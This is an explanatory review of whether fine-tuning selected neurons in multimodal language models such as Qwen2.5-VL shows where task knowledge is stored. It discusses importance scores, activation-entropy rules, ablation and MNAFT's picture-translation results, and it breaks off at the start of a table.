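# Fine-tuning selected neurons in multimodal language models: does it show where task knowledge is stored?

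## Neurons, fine-tuning and three meanings of "localised"

Selective fine-tuning adapts a trained neural network to a new task by changing only some of its neurons. Researchers have applied it to multimodal language models, which join a language model to an image encoder through a connector so that the model can answer in text about pictures. The usual method first gives each neuron an importance score, which estimates how much the neuron matters to the model's output or errors on a sample of the task. Training then changes only the neurons selected by these scores.

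Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *MNAFT* to teach Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from Alibaba with about 3 billion parameters, to translate text inside pictures. One test picture shows product packaging with an English sentence and a logo. The model as released produced a German fragment about smartphones and cards, including words that are not on the packaging. After training, it produced a whole German sentence saying that the practical magnetic clasp keeps your phone and cards safe, with one article in the wrong gender. Although training changed only selected neurons, the model outperformed a fully fine-tuned copy on all six translation tasks.

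A better score after fine-tuning the selected neurons does not show where the skill is stored. The knowledge needed for translating pictures may be in those neurons, or they may only be a good place to make a change, with most of what the model needs for the task somewhere else. Experiments that could distinguish these two possibilities need access to a model's weights, so most of them use open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. It is unclear how far their results carry over to much larger systems.

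### From a picture to a word

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model processes an image. The software first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. An image of 560 by 560 pixels gives 1,600 patches. The image encoder represents each patch as a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers, and revises these vectors over 32 layers. In four of the layers, a patch can take in information from the whole image. In the other 28, it can take in information only from its neighbourhood of at most 8 by 8 patches.

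The connector then joins the vectors of each group of four adjacent patches end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network, which returns a single vector of 2,048 numbers. The language model uses vectors of the same length for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 1,600 patches become 400 vectors, which the language model handles much as it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors as going into the model's context like the embedding of any other token. The same context also contains the instruction to translate, written in ordinary words.

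The language model in the 3-billion-parameter version has 36 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block. The attention block moves information between positions, for instance from the patches that show a printed word to the position where the model predicts the next German word. The MLP block works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each of roughly 152,000 tokens. It outputs one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the translation is complete.

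This three-part design is still in use. The newer model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) keeps the encoder, connector and language model, and adds connections that feed features from several encoder layers into the language model at several depths.

### What counts as a neuron

The neurons in question are in the MLP blocks. Write x for the vector that arrives at such a block. The block's output is then

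$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i h_i(x)\, v_i$$

where i runs over the block's hidden units. The activation h_i is a single number, which the block computes from x with the input weights of unit i. The output weights v_i are a fixed list of numbers, as long as x itself. A neuron here means one hidden unit together with the weights that feed it and the weights through which it writes its output. Its input weights determine which inputs make it active, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream when it is. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, define it in the same way.

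In Qwen2.5-VL each neuron has two sets of input weights, g_i and u_i, and its activation is

$$h_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Each neuron has three lists of 2,048 numbers, which makes 6,144 weights.

The released 3-billion-parameter model has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 36 language layers, or 396,288 neurons in total, and the image encoder has roughly 110,000 more. (The technical report gives 4,864 units per layer, which looks like an error. That would put only 1.1 billion weights in the language model's neurons, too few for a model of this size, while 11,008 units give 2.4 billion.) Other small models have similar numbers of neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) counts 348,160 in Google's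 Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers of 10,240. The weights of the attention blocks are not part of any neuron in this sense.

Papers define "neuron" differently, and their counts can differ enormously. Li and colleagues refer to neuron i in a layer with a weight matrix and a bias, but do not specify in their formulas which of the layer's several matrices they mean. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, count over 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model. Qwen's language model of that size has 80 layers of 29,568 hidden units, or about 2.4 million in total. A claim that a tiny fraction of neurons controls a behaviour therefore means little unless the reader knows the total number of neurons.

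### Changing weights and switching neurons off

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a task. For picture translation, each example is an image with the correct translation, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that translation. The training software calculates the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Li and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples per task, and their full fine-tuning updated both the vision and the language layers. On one dataset it used 94.3 gigabytes of GPU memory.

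LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the common way to fine-tune with fewer resources, and it took 12.2 gigabytes in the same comparison. It freezes the original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 2,048 by 11,008 has 22.5 million entries, but its correction has only 104,448 trainable numbers when the thin dimension is 8, as in this comparison. The product of the two thin matrices is still as large as the original, so adding it generally changes every neuron that the matrix serves.

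A gradient mask does single them out. It is a pattern of ones and zeros, with a one for every weight of a chosen neuron, and the training software multiplies the gradient by it before each step:

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\,(\nabla_W L \odot M)$$

Here W is the weights, L the loss, M the mask, α the step size and ⊙ entry-by-entry multiplication. A weight does not change where M is zero. The frozen neurons still take part in every calculation, during training and afterwards, and they affect the gradient for each chosen neuron. So the chosen neurons learn whatever lowers the loss given everything else the model already computes, which may be much less than the whole task. Jin and colleagues use a mask for the opposite purpose. While teaching a language model to handle images, they block changes to the neurons most associated with text to protect the model's existing abilities.

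Neuron ablation means switching off neurons in a running model, usually by setting their activations to zero, and looking at what the model loses. It involves no training. For example, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model from Meta, that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The six are spread over six layers. When all six were set to zero, the most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Over 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median change in the model's predictions was 4.99, measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Switching off six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

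They also ran the reverse test, keeping the six and four neurons that are active on almost any text, and switching off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. But removing any one of the six did almost no damage because the others made up for it, so ablating neurons one at a time would have missed them.

Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary value. If a neuron's activation is seldom zero in ordinary operation, part of the damage from setting it to zero comes from the unusual value itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues therefore set activations to their average over a dataset in the main tests of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

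### Storage, use and trainability

"Localised" can refer to where the model stores some knowledge (storage), which parts it needs when it answers (use), or where a change is easy to make (trainability).

Suppose a firm keeps its customers' addresses in a filing cabinet and sends all its letters through one franking machine. If the machine breaks, no letters go out, even though it holds no addresses. When a customer moves, the quickest fix is to tape a note with her new address to the out-tray. This works, but the cabinet still contains the old address. The addresses are stored in the cabinet, using them also depends on the machine, and the easiest place to make a change is the tray. Someone who saw only that the note worked could easily conclude, wrongly, that the firm stores its addresses on the out-tray.

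Ablation tests whether a model uses a neuron, which is weak evidence that the neuron stores knowledge, as Qin and colleagues inadvertently show. When they masked three units in Qwen2.5-72B, its score fell to zero on seven benchmarks covering subjects including factual questions, computer code and mathematics. One of these tested grade-school mathematics in several languages, on which the model had previously scored 91%. Three units could not plausibly contain all that knowledge, but the model needs them for all of these tasks. Ablation also doesn't show that only the selected neurons could serve. Using three sets of questions, Cavus and colleagues picked out 10, 8 and 4 neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activity predicts when the model will answer falsely. In 19 of these 22 cases, the neuron's activity correlated strongly (above 0.7) with that of some neuron outside the selected set, so another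 run of the selection could well have picked a different one.

Storage is harder to test, because the experimenter needs to know in advance where the knowledge is. One way is to put it in a chosen place. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, wrote new information into a small subset of a model's weights and then checked whether localisation methods could find that subset. (Their companion benchmark, which switches off neurons to make a model forget a memorised text, tests use.) *LACUNA* (2026) also fixes the location before the model sees the data, and explains why this is necessary. If one method's answer is treated as the truth when judging another, the comparison measures only whether the two methods agree.

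Researchers test trainability by training different parts of the model and comparing the results. For selective fine-tuning, the relevant comparison is between the selected neurons and a matched random control, which is the same number of neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Without this control, a good score shows that the selected neurons can learn the task, but not whether almost any others could have learned it too.

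The best-known evidence that these senses differ in practice comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They applied Causal Tracing to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. This technique scrambles the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", copies an internal state from an undisturbed run back into the model, and measures how far the right answer recovers. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of an edit was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer that editors normally choose, and near zero at most others, so tracing gave no guidance on where to make the change. Hase and colleagues describe tracing as a way to find where a fact is stored, but strictly it is a measurement on a running model, and so closer to showing where the fact is used. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026)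 similarly distinguishes the neurons through which a model accesses facts about a person or place when it answers from lasting edits to its weights.

In multimodal models, the layers that matter most in use can also be good layers to train. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, found that cutting out image processing does the most harm in the middle layers of the language model. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B, an open model, gave 98.9% of the performance of full fine-tuning, but training only the layers outside that range still gave 93.7%. In a second model, OneVision-4B, the corresponding figures were 100.4% and 98.0%. On these averages, training the middle layers had a small advantage.

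Researchers have interpreted the success of selective fine-tuning in three main ways. The first is that the selected neurons hold the task's knowledge, and training them works because it changes that knowledge directly. The second is that the neurons are a convenient place to store a change, so the success of fine-tuning is evidence only of how trainable they are. The third is that single neurons are the wrong unit for the question, because a network represents more features than it has neurons and the features must share them, which is known as superposition.

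## How general and specific neurons are identified

All three views concern the selected neurons, but which neurons are selected depends on how researchers score them. Li and colleagues estimate how much the loss depends on each neuron. Most other groups measure how active a neuron is, and one compares the neuron's weights before and after training. A neuron can rank high on one measure and low on another.

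### Probing the model

Li and colleagues first run the released model on examples of picture translation with two kinds of instruction. One, "What is the text in the picture?", is meant to engage neurons used to read text in images. The other supplies the text from the picture, names the source and target languages, and asks for a translation. The model can answer this second prompt without reading the picture, so the resulting scores should reflect translating more than reading. They do not explain in the paper how they combine the scores from the two instructions.

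The scores cover six tasks, each pairing a dataset with a translation direction. The tasks differ in their images as well as their languages. The Chinese-to-English examples are product images from a shopping site, while the French-to-English examples are sentences printed on randomly coloured backgrounds. A neuron that scores high only on the Chinese-to-English task could therefore be specific to Chinese or to product images. German to English occurs in two of the datasets, which would allow a partial check of whether neurons are specific to the language or the dataset, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

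### Estimating the effect on the loss

The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to switch it off and record how much the loss rises. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has about half a million neurons, so testing each one would take about half a million runs over the data. Li and colleagues instead estimate the rise with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value and slope there.

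Write L(h) for the loss when neuron i has activation h, and h_i for the activation that it actually has. Ablation raises the loss by

$$\Delta L = L(0) - L(h_i)$$

Expanding L around zero and keeping only the first-order term gives

$$L(h_i) \approx L(0) + L'(0)\,h_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta L \approx -L'(0)\,h_i$$

The importance score is the size of this quantity, |L′(0) h_i|.

There is a difficulty here. L′(0) is the slope at a point where the neuron is already off, and finding it takes a separate run for each neuron, which is the cost that the approximation was supposed to avoid. The formula that Li and colleagues go on to use is

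$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\,h_i\right|$$

and they do not specify the point at which to take the slope. It is almost certainly the actual activation. One forward and one backward pass through the network give that slope for every neuron, and the whole identification stage took about two minutes on one dataset and three on another. The formula also has a derivation of its own. Expanding around h_i gives L(0) ≈ L(h_i) − L′(h_i) h_i, and therefore ΔL ≈ −L′(h_i) h_i.

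The two versions can give very different scores when the loss is curved. For example, if the loss were L(h) = (h − 2)² and the neuron's actual activation were 2, ablating the neuron would raise the loss from 0 to 4. The slope is −4 at zero and 0 at the actual activation, so the scores would be 8 and 0. The practical version can therefore miss a neuron whose activation is already close to ideal, because a small change in the activation barely affects the loss, even though removing the neuron would raise it.

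Each token yields one such number, and the score of neuron i on task m is the average over the tokens:

$$\Theta_m(i) = \frac{1}{T_m}\sum_{t}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i(t)}\,h_i(t)\right|$$

T_m is the number of tokens in the sample for that task. (The paper describes m as the number of neurons in a layer, which does not fit the formula and looks like a slip.)

The score takes the absolute value before averaging, so a neuron that lowers the loss on half the tokens and raises it by as much on the other half scores the same as one that always lowers it by that amount. A high score therefore means that the neuron affects the loss, whether it helps or hurts. The score also measures each neuron separately, so it could easily underrate a group of neurons that compensate for one another, like the six that Shilov and colleagues found for the article "an".

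### Choosing layers and cutting by variance

Next, Li and colleagues aggregate the neuron scores within each layer, apply an unspecified normalisation, and rank the layers. They do this separately for the image encoder and the language model, and keep the top few layers of each. Neurons in all other layers stay frozen, however high their scores. The number of layers to keep is a setting, but the paper does not give its value for either module.

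In each layer that the researchers keep, every neuron has one score per task. They compute the variance of each neuron's scores and sort the layer's p neurons from lowest to highest variance. The threshold is the variance at position ⌊εp⌋ (εp rounded down), where ε is a ratio they fix in advance. Neurons with a variance below the threshold are general, and those above it are specific. The paper doesn't give a value for ε either.

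Since the threshold is a position in a ranking, this procedure finds both general and specific neurons in any network, even one with random weights. With ε at 0.5, for example, it always classes half the neurons in a layer as general. Finding both groups is therefore not evidence of specialisation.

The gradient mask then allows updates to the layer's general neurons and to the specific neurons for the current language pair. Since every neuron in the layer is either general or specific, the mask freezes only the specific neurons for other language pairs, plus any neurons already removed by an importance filter. It is unclear whether the method includes such a filter. The overview describes selecting the most influential neurons first, but the threshold formula counts all neurons in the layer. The paper also gives no formula for assigning a specific neuron to a language pair. An obvious choice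 would be the pair on which the neuron scores highest.

Li and colleagues also compute the scores on the same 100 test items per task that they later use to evaluate the trained model. They argue that this is harmless because scoring changes no weights. But the loss used in the score depends on the reference translations, so the test answers influenced which neurons were trained, an advantage that full fine-tuning did not have. The effect is probably small, but a separate sample of 100 items would have avoided the problem.

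### An example with four neurons

The scores below are invented, in arbitrary units, for four neurons in one layer and three language pairs. The last column divides each neuron's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by its mean, to show how much its scores vary relative to their average.

| Neuron | German→English | English→German | English→Chinese | Mean | Variance | Relative variation |
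|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9.0 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 12 | 5.0 | 24.67 | 0.99 |

For neuron C, the differences from the mean are −2, 0 and 2. Their squares are 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67. Sorted by variance, the neurons are B, A, C, D.

With ε at 0.5, the threshold is the variance at position 2, which is 0.67. If a neuron at the threshold counts as general, B and A are general, and C and D are specific. Raising ε to 0.75 moves the threshold to the variance at position 3, which is 2.67, and C becomes general. C itself is unchanged, but German-to-English training would now certainly update it. With ε at 0.5, it might have stayed frozen as a neuron assigned to English-to-Chinese.

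Borderline neurons like C, whose highest score is twice its lowest, may be common. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) applied the same kind of Taylor score to a text-only translation model and found this ratio across language pairs in most neurons.

Neuron B has the lowest variance of the four, so it is the first to count as general, yet it hardly matters for any language pair. Its variance is low because all its scores are low. Relative to its own level it varies a good deal, with a score five times as high for English→Chinese as for German→English. A cutoff in the middle of the last column would make A and C general and B and D specific, but B belongs in neither group. Filtering by importance first solves this problem. If a neuron needs a mean score of at least 2, B is excluded, and "general" then means that a neuron matters about equally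 for all the pairs.

### Counting how often a neuron is active

The most common alternative leaves the loss out altogether. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, fed text-only models with Wikipedia articles in seven languages, 100 million tokens of each, and counted how often each neuron was active. For neuron i and language k, the activation probability is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero:

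$$p_i^k = \Pr\big(h_i > 0 \mid \text{language } k\big)$$

They divide these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one, and compute the entropy of the result:

$$q_i^k = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_j p_i^j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \log q_i^k$$

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when one or two languages account for most of a neuron's activity and highest when all languages contribute equally. The neurons with the lowest 1% of values count as language-specific.

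The entropy rule also needs a filter to exclude neurons that are rarely active in any language. A neuron that is active on 60% of the tokens in one language and 3% in each of two others has an entropy of 0.37, against 1.10 for a neuron that is equally active in all three. A neuron that is active on 0.6%, 0.03% and 0.03% of tokens also has an entropy of 0.37, because dividing the probabilities by their sum removes the overall level of activity. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's activation probability for at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, this threshold was 51.5%.

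A neuron can count as specific to more than one language. In that model the rule selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons, but the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron is specific to about 1.5 languages on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also notes that a neuron shared by several languages counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough. The other 99% of neurons can't usefully be called general, because they include neurons that are rarely active.

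The rule is still in use, for instance in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), but its results depend on the settings. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries cutoffs between 1% and 5%.

Activation frequency also leaves out a lot of what a neuron does. In models with two sets of input weights, Tang and colleagues check only whether the first factor of the activation, SiLU(g·x), is positive. If it is, the neuron counts as active, even though the second factor, u·x, can be so close to zero that the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Replacing the frequency with the average activation did not help. When they switched off the neurons this variant selected for one language, the model also got worse at other languages.

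Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, raise two more objections to LAPE. A neuron's entropy depends on which languages the experimenter includes, and negative activations, which LAPE counts as inactivity, may carry information. Their own rule scores a neuron by how often its activation exceeds the 90th percentile of the overall distribution. The formula as printed instead uses the 90th percentile of the neuron's own activations, which every neuron would exceed a tenth of the time. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion), the two rules selected largely different sets of neurons, so which neurons are identified as specific to Hindi, for example, can depend heavily on which reasonable rule is used.

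### Measuring how strongly it responds

Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, looked for neurons specific to a modality, such as text, images or sound. A prompt to a multimodal model usually mixes modalities, so they divide its tokens into sets by type and score each neuron on each set T separately. Three of their five scores are

$$\text{Prob} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbb{1}[h_i(t) > 0], \quad \text{Mean} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} h_i(t), \quad \text{Max} = \max_{t \in T} h_i(t)$$

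where the symbol 𝟙 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The other two are averages weighted by attention. In one, a token counts for more the more attention it receives from other tokens, and in the other, the more attention it pays to them. Huang and colleagues combine the five as a weighted sum, add up the results over many examples, and select the highest values, up to 2% of the neurons. They can fix the number of neurons per layer, per modality, both or neither.

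They use other scores besides Prob because some neurons may be active often but weakly, and others rarely but strongly. To compare the scores, they switched off the selected neurons in Qwen2-VL and measured accuracy on a test. Accuracy stayed at 0.89 to 0.90 when they switched off random neurons, and was 0.88 or 0.89 when they selected neurons by Prob alone. With an equal mix of Mean and Max, and no limits per layer or modality, it fell to 0.17. But the same mix gave 0.81 to 0.83 under the other three selection schemes, and an equal mix of all five scores without limits gave 0.90, no different from random. Because the results vary so much with the scores and selection scheme, it is hard to say that a model has one definite set of modality-specific neurons.

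All five scores leave out the neuron's output weights, which Jin and colleagues include. Their score for neuron i on a set of examples D is

$$s_i(D) = \lVert v_i \rVert \cdot \mathrm{RMS}_D(h_i)$$

Root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared activation, so negative activations count as much as positive ones. The score is the typical length of the vector h_i v_i that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

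They compute this score on 2,048 examples with images and again on 2,048 text prompts. In each layer, they take the smallest group of neurons that accounts for 80% of the total score on text, and do the same for images. Neurons only in the text group are called language neurons, and those only in the image group are multimodal neurons. Neurons in both groups are shared, and those in neither are reserve neurons. In most layers, roughly 45% of neurons are shared, 20% are language, 20% are multimodal and 15% are reserve.

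This separates two kinds of neurons that a variance cut without a filter would treat as general. Shared and reserve neurons both respond about equally to text and images, but shared neurons respond strongly and reserve neurons weakly. In the example above, neuron A resembles a shared neuron and neuron B a reserve neuron. Jin and colleagues restrain changes to shared neurons and let reserve neurons change freely.

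The proportions also indicate that this kind of importance is widely spread. On text, it takes about 65% of the neurons to reach 80% of the total score, compared with 80% if all neurons scored the same. The 1% or 2% in the other studies is much smaller, but the experimenters chose that percentage. A long output vector may still have little effect, because later layers may not use it or another neuron may cancel it. Jin and colleagues describe the roles they assign to neurons as approximations based on responses, not as causal explanations.

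### Comparing weights before and after training

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Focus on Neuron*, select neurons by what fine-tuning does to them. They first fine-tune all the weights of a text-only model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and then compare each neuron's weights w in the original with its weights w′ in the trained copy:

$$S = \frac{w \cdot w'}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert w' \rVert}$$

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Xu and colleagues classify the neurons with the lowest values as sensitive, then return to the original model and train only those. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix, so the input weights and the output weights of one hidden unit can count as two neurons.

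Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to measuring trainability, while the Taylor score estimates how much the model uses a neuron. Neither tests whether the neuron stores task knowledge. For example, a neuron may store essential knowledge but change little in training because its weights already suit the task.

The similarity doesn't register changes in length alone. If a row of weights doubles in length without changing direction, the similarity stays at 1, although the neuron's behaviour changes a lot. A change of the same size also alters the direction of a short row more than that of a long one. A perpendicular change of 0.1 lowers the similarity to 0.995 for a row of length 1 and to 0.894 for a row of length 0.2. Selecting neurons by low similarity may therefore favour those with small weights to some extent, whereas the score of Jin and colleagues grows with the size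 of the output weights.

The selection is at least fairly stable. Xu and colleagues repeated it with different data, with five times as much data, and after only 800 training steps. Different runs shared 61% to 63% of their selected neurons when 3% of all neurons were selected, and 71% to 76% when 12% were. Two random selections of those sizes would share only about 3% and 12%. Still, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the "sensitive" neurons changed with the details of the training run.

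### Which layers the neurons are in

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the entropy rule to two multimodal models, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, both of which use the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. They compared five kinds of pictures, each paired with questions, instead of languages. In each part of the model, they selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned a neuron to a kind of picture if its activation probability for that kind exceeded a threshold. The printed formula uses the raw probabilities, which would make a neuron that is never active look perfectly specific, but the text describes the normalised version. The table shows how many neurons they found in the image encoder and the language model.

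| Kind of picture | LLaVA-NeXT, encoder | LLaVA-NeXT, language model | InstructBLIP, encoder | InstructBLIP, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 65 | 683 | 94 | 410 |
| Medical images | 233 | 915 | 488 | 774 |
| Driving | 168 | 1,536 | 279 | 1,567 |
| Documents | 409 | 423 | 916 | 556 |
| Remote sensing | 465 | 2,120 | 891 | 1,419 |

Of the five kinds of pictures, documents are the closest to picture translation, and their neurons are distributed differently from the rest. LLaVA-NeXT has almost as many document neurons in its encoder as in its language model, although the language model has more than three times as many neurons overall. InstructBLIP has considerably more document neurons in its encoder than in its language model. For the other four kinds of pictures, both systems have more in the language model.

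Huo and colleagues interpret a high count of domain-specific neurons as a sign that a domain is demanding for the model, but the count also depends on which domains are compared. Any rule based on differences will tend to assign more neurons to a domain that differs from the rest, and remote-sensing images look unlike the other four kinds.

In both language models, the number of specific neurons falls sharply partway through the intermediate layers and rises again near the output. Huo and colleagues suggest that the early layers align the image vectors with the word representations, the middle layers process both in a common form, and the last layers produce the answer. In the image encoders, the specific neurons are mostly in the shallow and intermediate layers. Document neurons cluster near the input, which fits with print consisting of simple lines and shapes.

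Switching off the specific neurons had little effect on the answers. In LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy on remote sensing fell from 42.5% to 38.5%, and the score on documents fell from 59.2 to 57.0, while the score on driving rose from 20.6 to 24.2. The effect inside the model was much larger. For documents, the vectors in the last layer changed by 47%, compared with 22% when Huo and colleagues switched off the same number of random neurons. However, almost all of this change came from the encoder. Switching off only the selected neurons in the language model changed these vectors by 0.1% or less for every kind of picture. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully use what they represent about each domain. A simpler explanation, at least for the language model, is that the entropy rule selects neurons by how selectively they activate, and many such neurons have little influence on anything.

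The neurons that Huang and colleagues selected in Qwen2-VL had far more effect. Switching off 2% of neurons lowered the average score over four benchmarks from 0.56 to as little as 0.24. Switching off 1% did little damage, while at 5% the model nearly collapsed. Most of these neurons were in the shallow layers, with a small group in the last ones, and Huang and colleagues infer that the model combines modalities mainly in its early layers. This distribution may partly result from the scores used to select neurons. Mean and Max use raw activations, so a selection that compares neurons across layers will favour any layer where activations are generally large.

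The neurons were also less tied to the data used to select them than the word "specific" suggests. The intact model scored 0.90 on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images. Switching off neurons that Huang and colleagues had selected with TextVQA itself lowered the score to 0.75, but switching off neurons they had selected with questions about videos lowered it to 0.38.

Even the same rule can give different distributions of neurons across layers in different models. In the largest LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons clustered at both ends, with about 7,000 in the second layer, only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Mondal and colleagues used the same rule and the same seven languages on Llama 3.1 8B. Counting a neuron once for each language it belongs to, they found 942 in the 29th of its 32 layers and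 just 5 in the second. This model has almost no cluster near the input, where, according to Tang and colleagues, the model converts different languages into a common form.

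## The view that the selected neurons hold the task's knowledge

Researchers who think that the selected neurons hold a task's knowledge argue that neurons specialise during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general data. Some come to respond mainly to one language, others to visual features, and others connect the two. Full fine-tuning changes all of them at once, so it can damage general knowledge that the model still needs and mix up features that belong to different languages. In their view, training only the relevant neurons improves the skill where it is already stored and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

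Li and colleagues use this view to argue for MNAFT. They describe the scoring stage as drawing a "functional map" of the network, and they expect the method to work for captioning and for questions about pictures too, because they think every large network divides up its work in this way. Jin and colleagues likewise list MNAFT among studies that connect groups of neurons with particular kinds of knowledge and behaviour.

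Recent work does find some kind of specialisation. *SelectInfer* (2026), a method for running language models on small devices, recorded which 40% of neurons were most active on small batches of prompts. These sets overlapped by 59% to 70% for batches from the same task, but by only 24% to 26% for different tasks, which is no more than expected from random sets of that size. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) searches for the neurons behind single facts and finds separate sets of up to 1,000 neurons for the same fact, depending on whether it comes up in text, a picture or both.

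If the view is right, training only the selected neurons should be enough to teach the model the task and should leave its other abilities intact. Switching those neurons off should reduce performance on that task more than on others.

### MNAFT's results on six tasks

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 100,000 training examples and 100 test items for each task. Li and colleagues score the translations with METEOR and BLEU, both on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, while METEOR also considers synonyms and word order. Each table cell gives METEOR first and BLEU second. In the third column, the untrained model received the text of the picture in writing.

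| Task | Untrained | Untrained, with text | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | MNAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOIT, Chinese→English | 44.8 / 28.1 | 51.9 / 35.6 | 68.5 / 51.4 | 62.2 / 45.7 | 75.1 / 54.6 |
| IIMT, German→English | 46.5 / 27.0 | 48.4 / 29.8 | 54.6 / 36.5 | 56.9 / 38.4 | 67.9 / 38.0 |
| IIMT, French→English | 49.4 / 31.6 | 56.7 / 39.9 | 59.9 / 42.3 | 60.5 / 44.5 | 67.0 / 45.0 |
| MIT-10M, German→English | 28.4 / 19.1 | 63.2 / 50.7 | 62.6 / 49.6 | 57.1 / 40.6 | 79.8 / 56.8 |
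| MIT-10M, English→German | 31.3 / 24.3 | 63.6 / 55.1 | 50.0 / 37.4 | 46.1 / 35.6 | 54.7 / 42.0 |
| OPUS-MIT-5M, English→Chinese | 63.3 / 46.8 | 60.9 / 45.2 | 65.5 / 50.3 | 66.7 / 51.8 | 75.2 / 60.7 |

MNAFT beat full fine-tuning on every task by both measures, with an average lead of 9.8 METEOR points and 4.9 BLEU points. On ECOIT, the product images from a Chinese shopping site, METEOR rose from 44.8 to 68.5 with full fine-tuning and to 75.1 with MNAFT. On OPUS-MIT-5M, full fine-tuning added 2.2 points to the original 63.3, while MNAFT added 11.9. MNAFT also had higher METEOR scores on all six tasks than LoRA and three related methods that train few weights. Systems built specifically to translate text in pictures came closer to MNAFT on ECOIT, where the best, Translatotron-V, scored 73.1.

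The size of the advantage depends on the measure. On the German-to-English IIMT task, MNAFT was 13.3 METEOR points ahead of full fine-tuning but only 1.5 BLEU points ahead, and LoRA had a slightly higher BLEU score than either. Li and colleagues give no error bars, and with 100 test items, a difference of a few points on one task is weak evidence. Still, chance alone would rarely put one method ahead of another on all six tasks.

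The column with the text supplied gives some idea of what the training taught. On the English-to-German MIT-10M task, the untrained model scored 31.3 from the picture and 63.6 from the written text, well above MNAFT's 54.7. It could already translate these sentences, and its main difficulty was reading them. On OPUS-MIT-5M, having the text did not help, so the improvement there must have come from something other than reading, perhaps from learning the style of the reference translations. "The task's knowledge" may therefore mean different things for different datasets, and may be only partly knowledge of how to translate.

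Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. With both models, MNAFT had a higher METEOR score than full fine-tuning and LoRA on all six tasks. The charts of these results don't give exact figures, but the advantage is evidently not limited to one small model.

### Training general and specific neurons separately

If the knowledge were mainly in one type of neuron, training that type alone should bring most of the benefit. Li and colleagues tested this on two tasks by training only the general neurons, only the specific ones, or all neurons in the vision and language layers.

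| Trained part | ECOIT, METEOR | ECOIT, BLEU | OPUS-MIT-5M, METEOR | OPUS-MIT-5M, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
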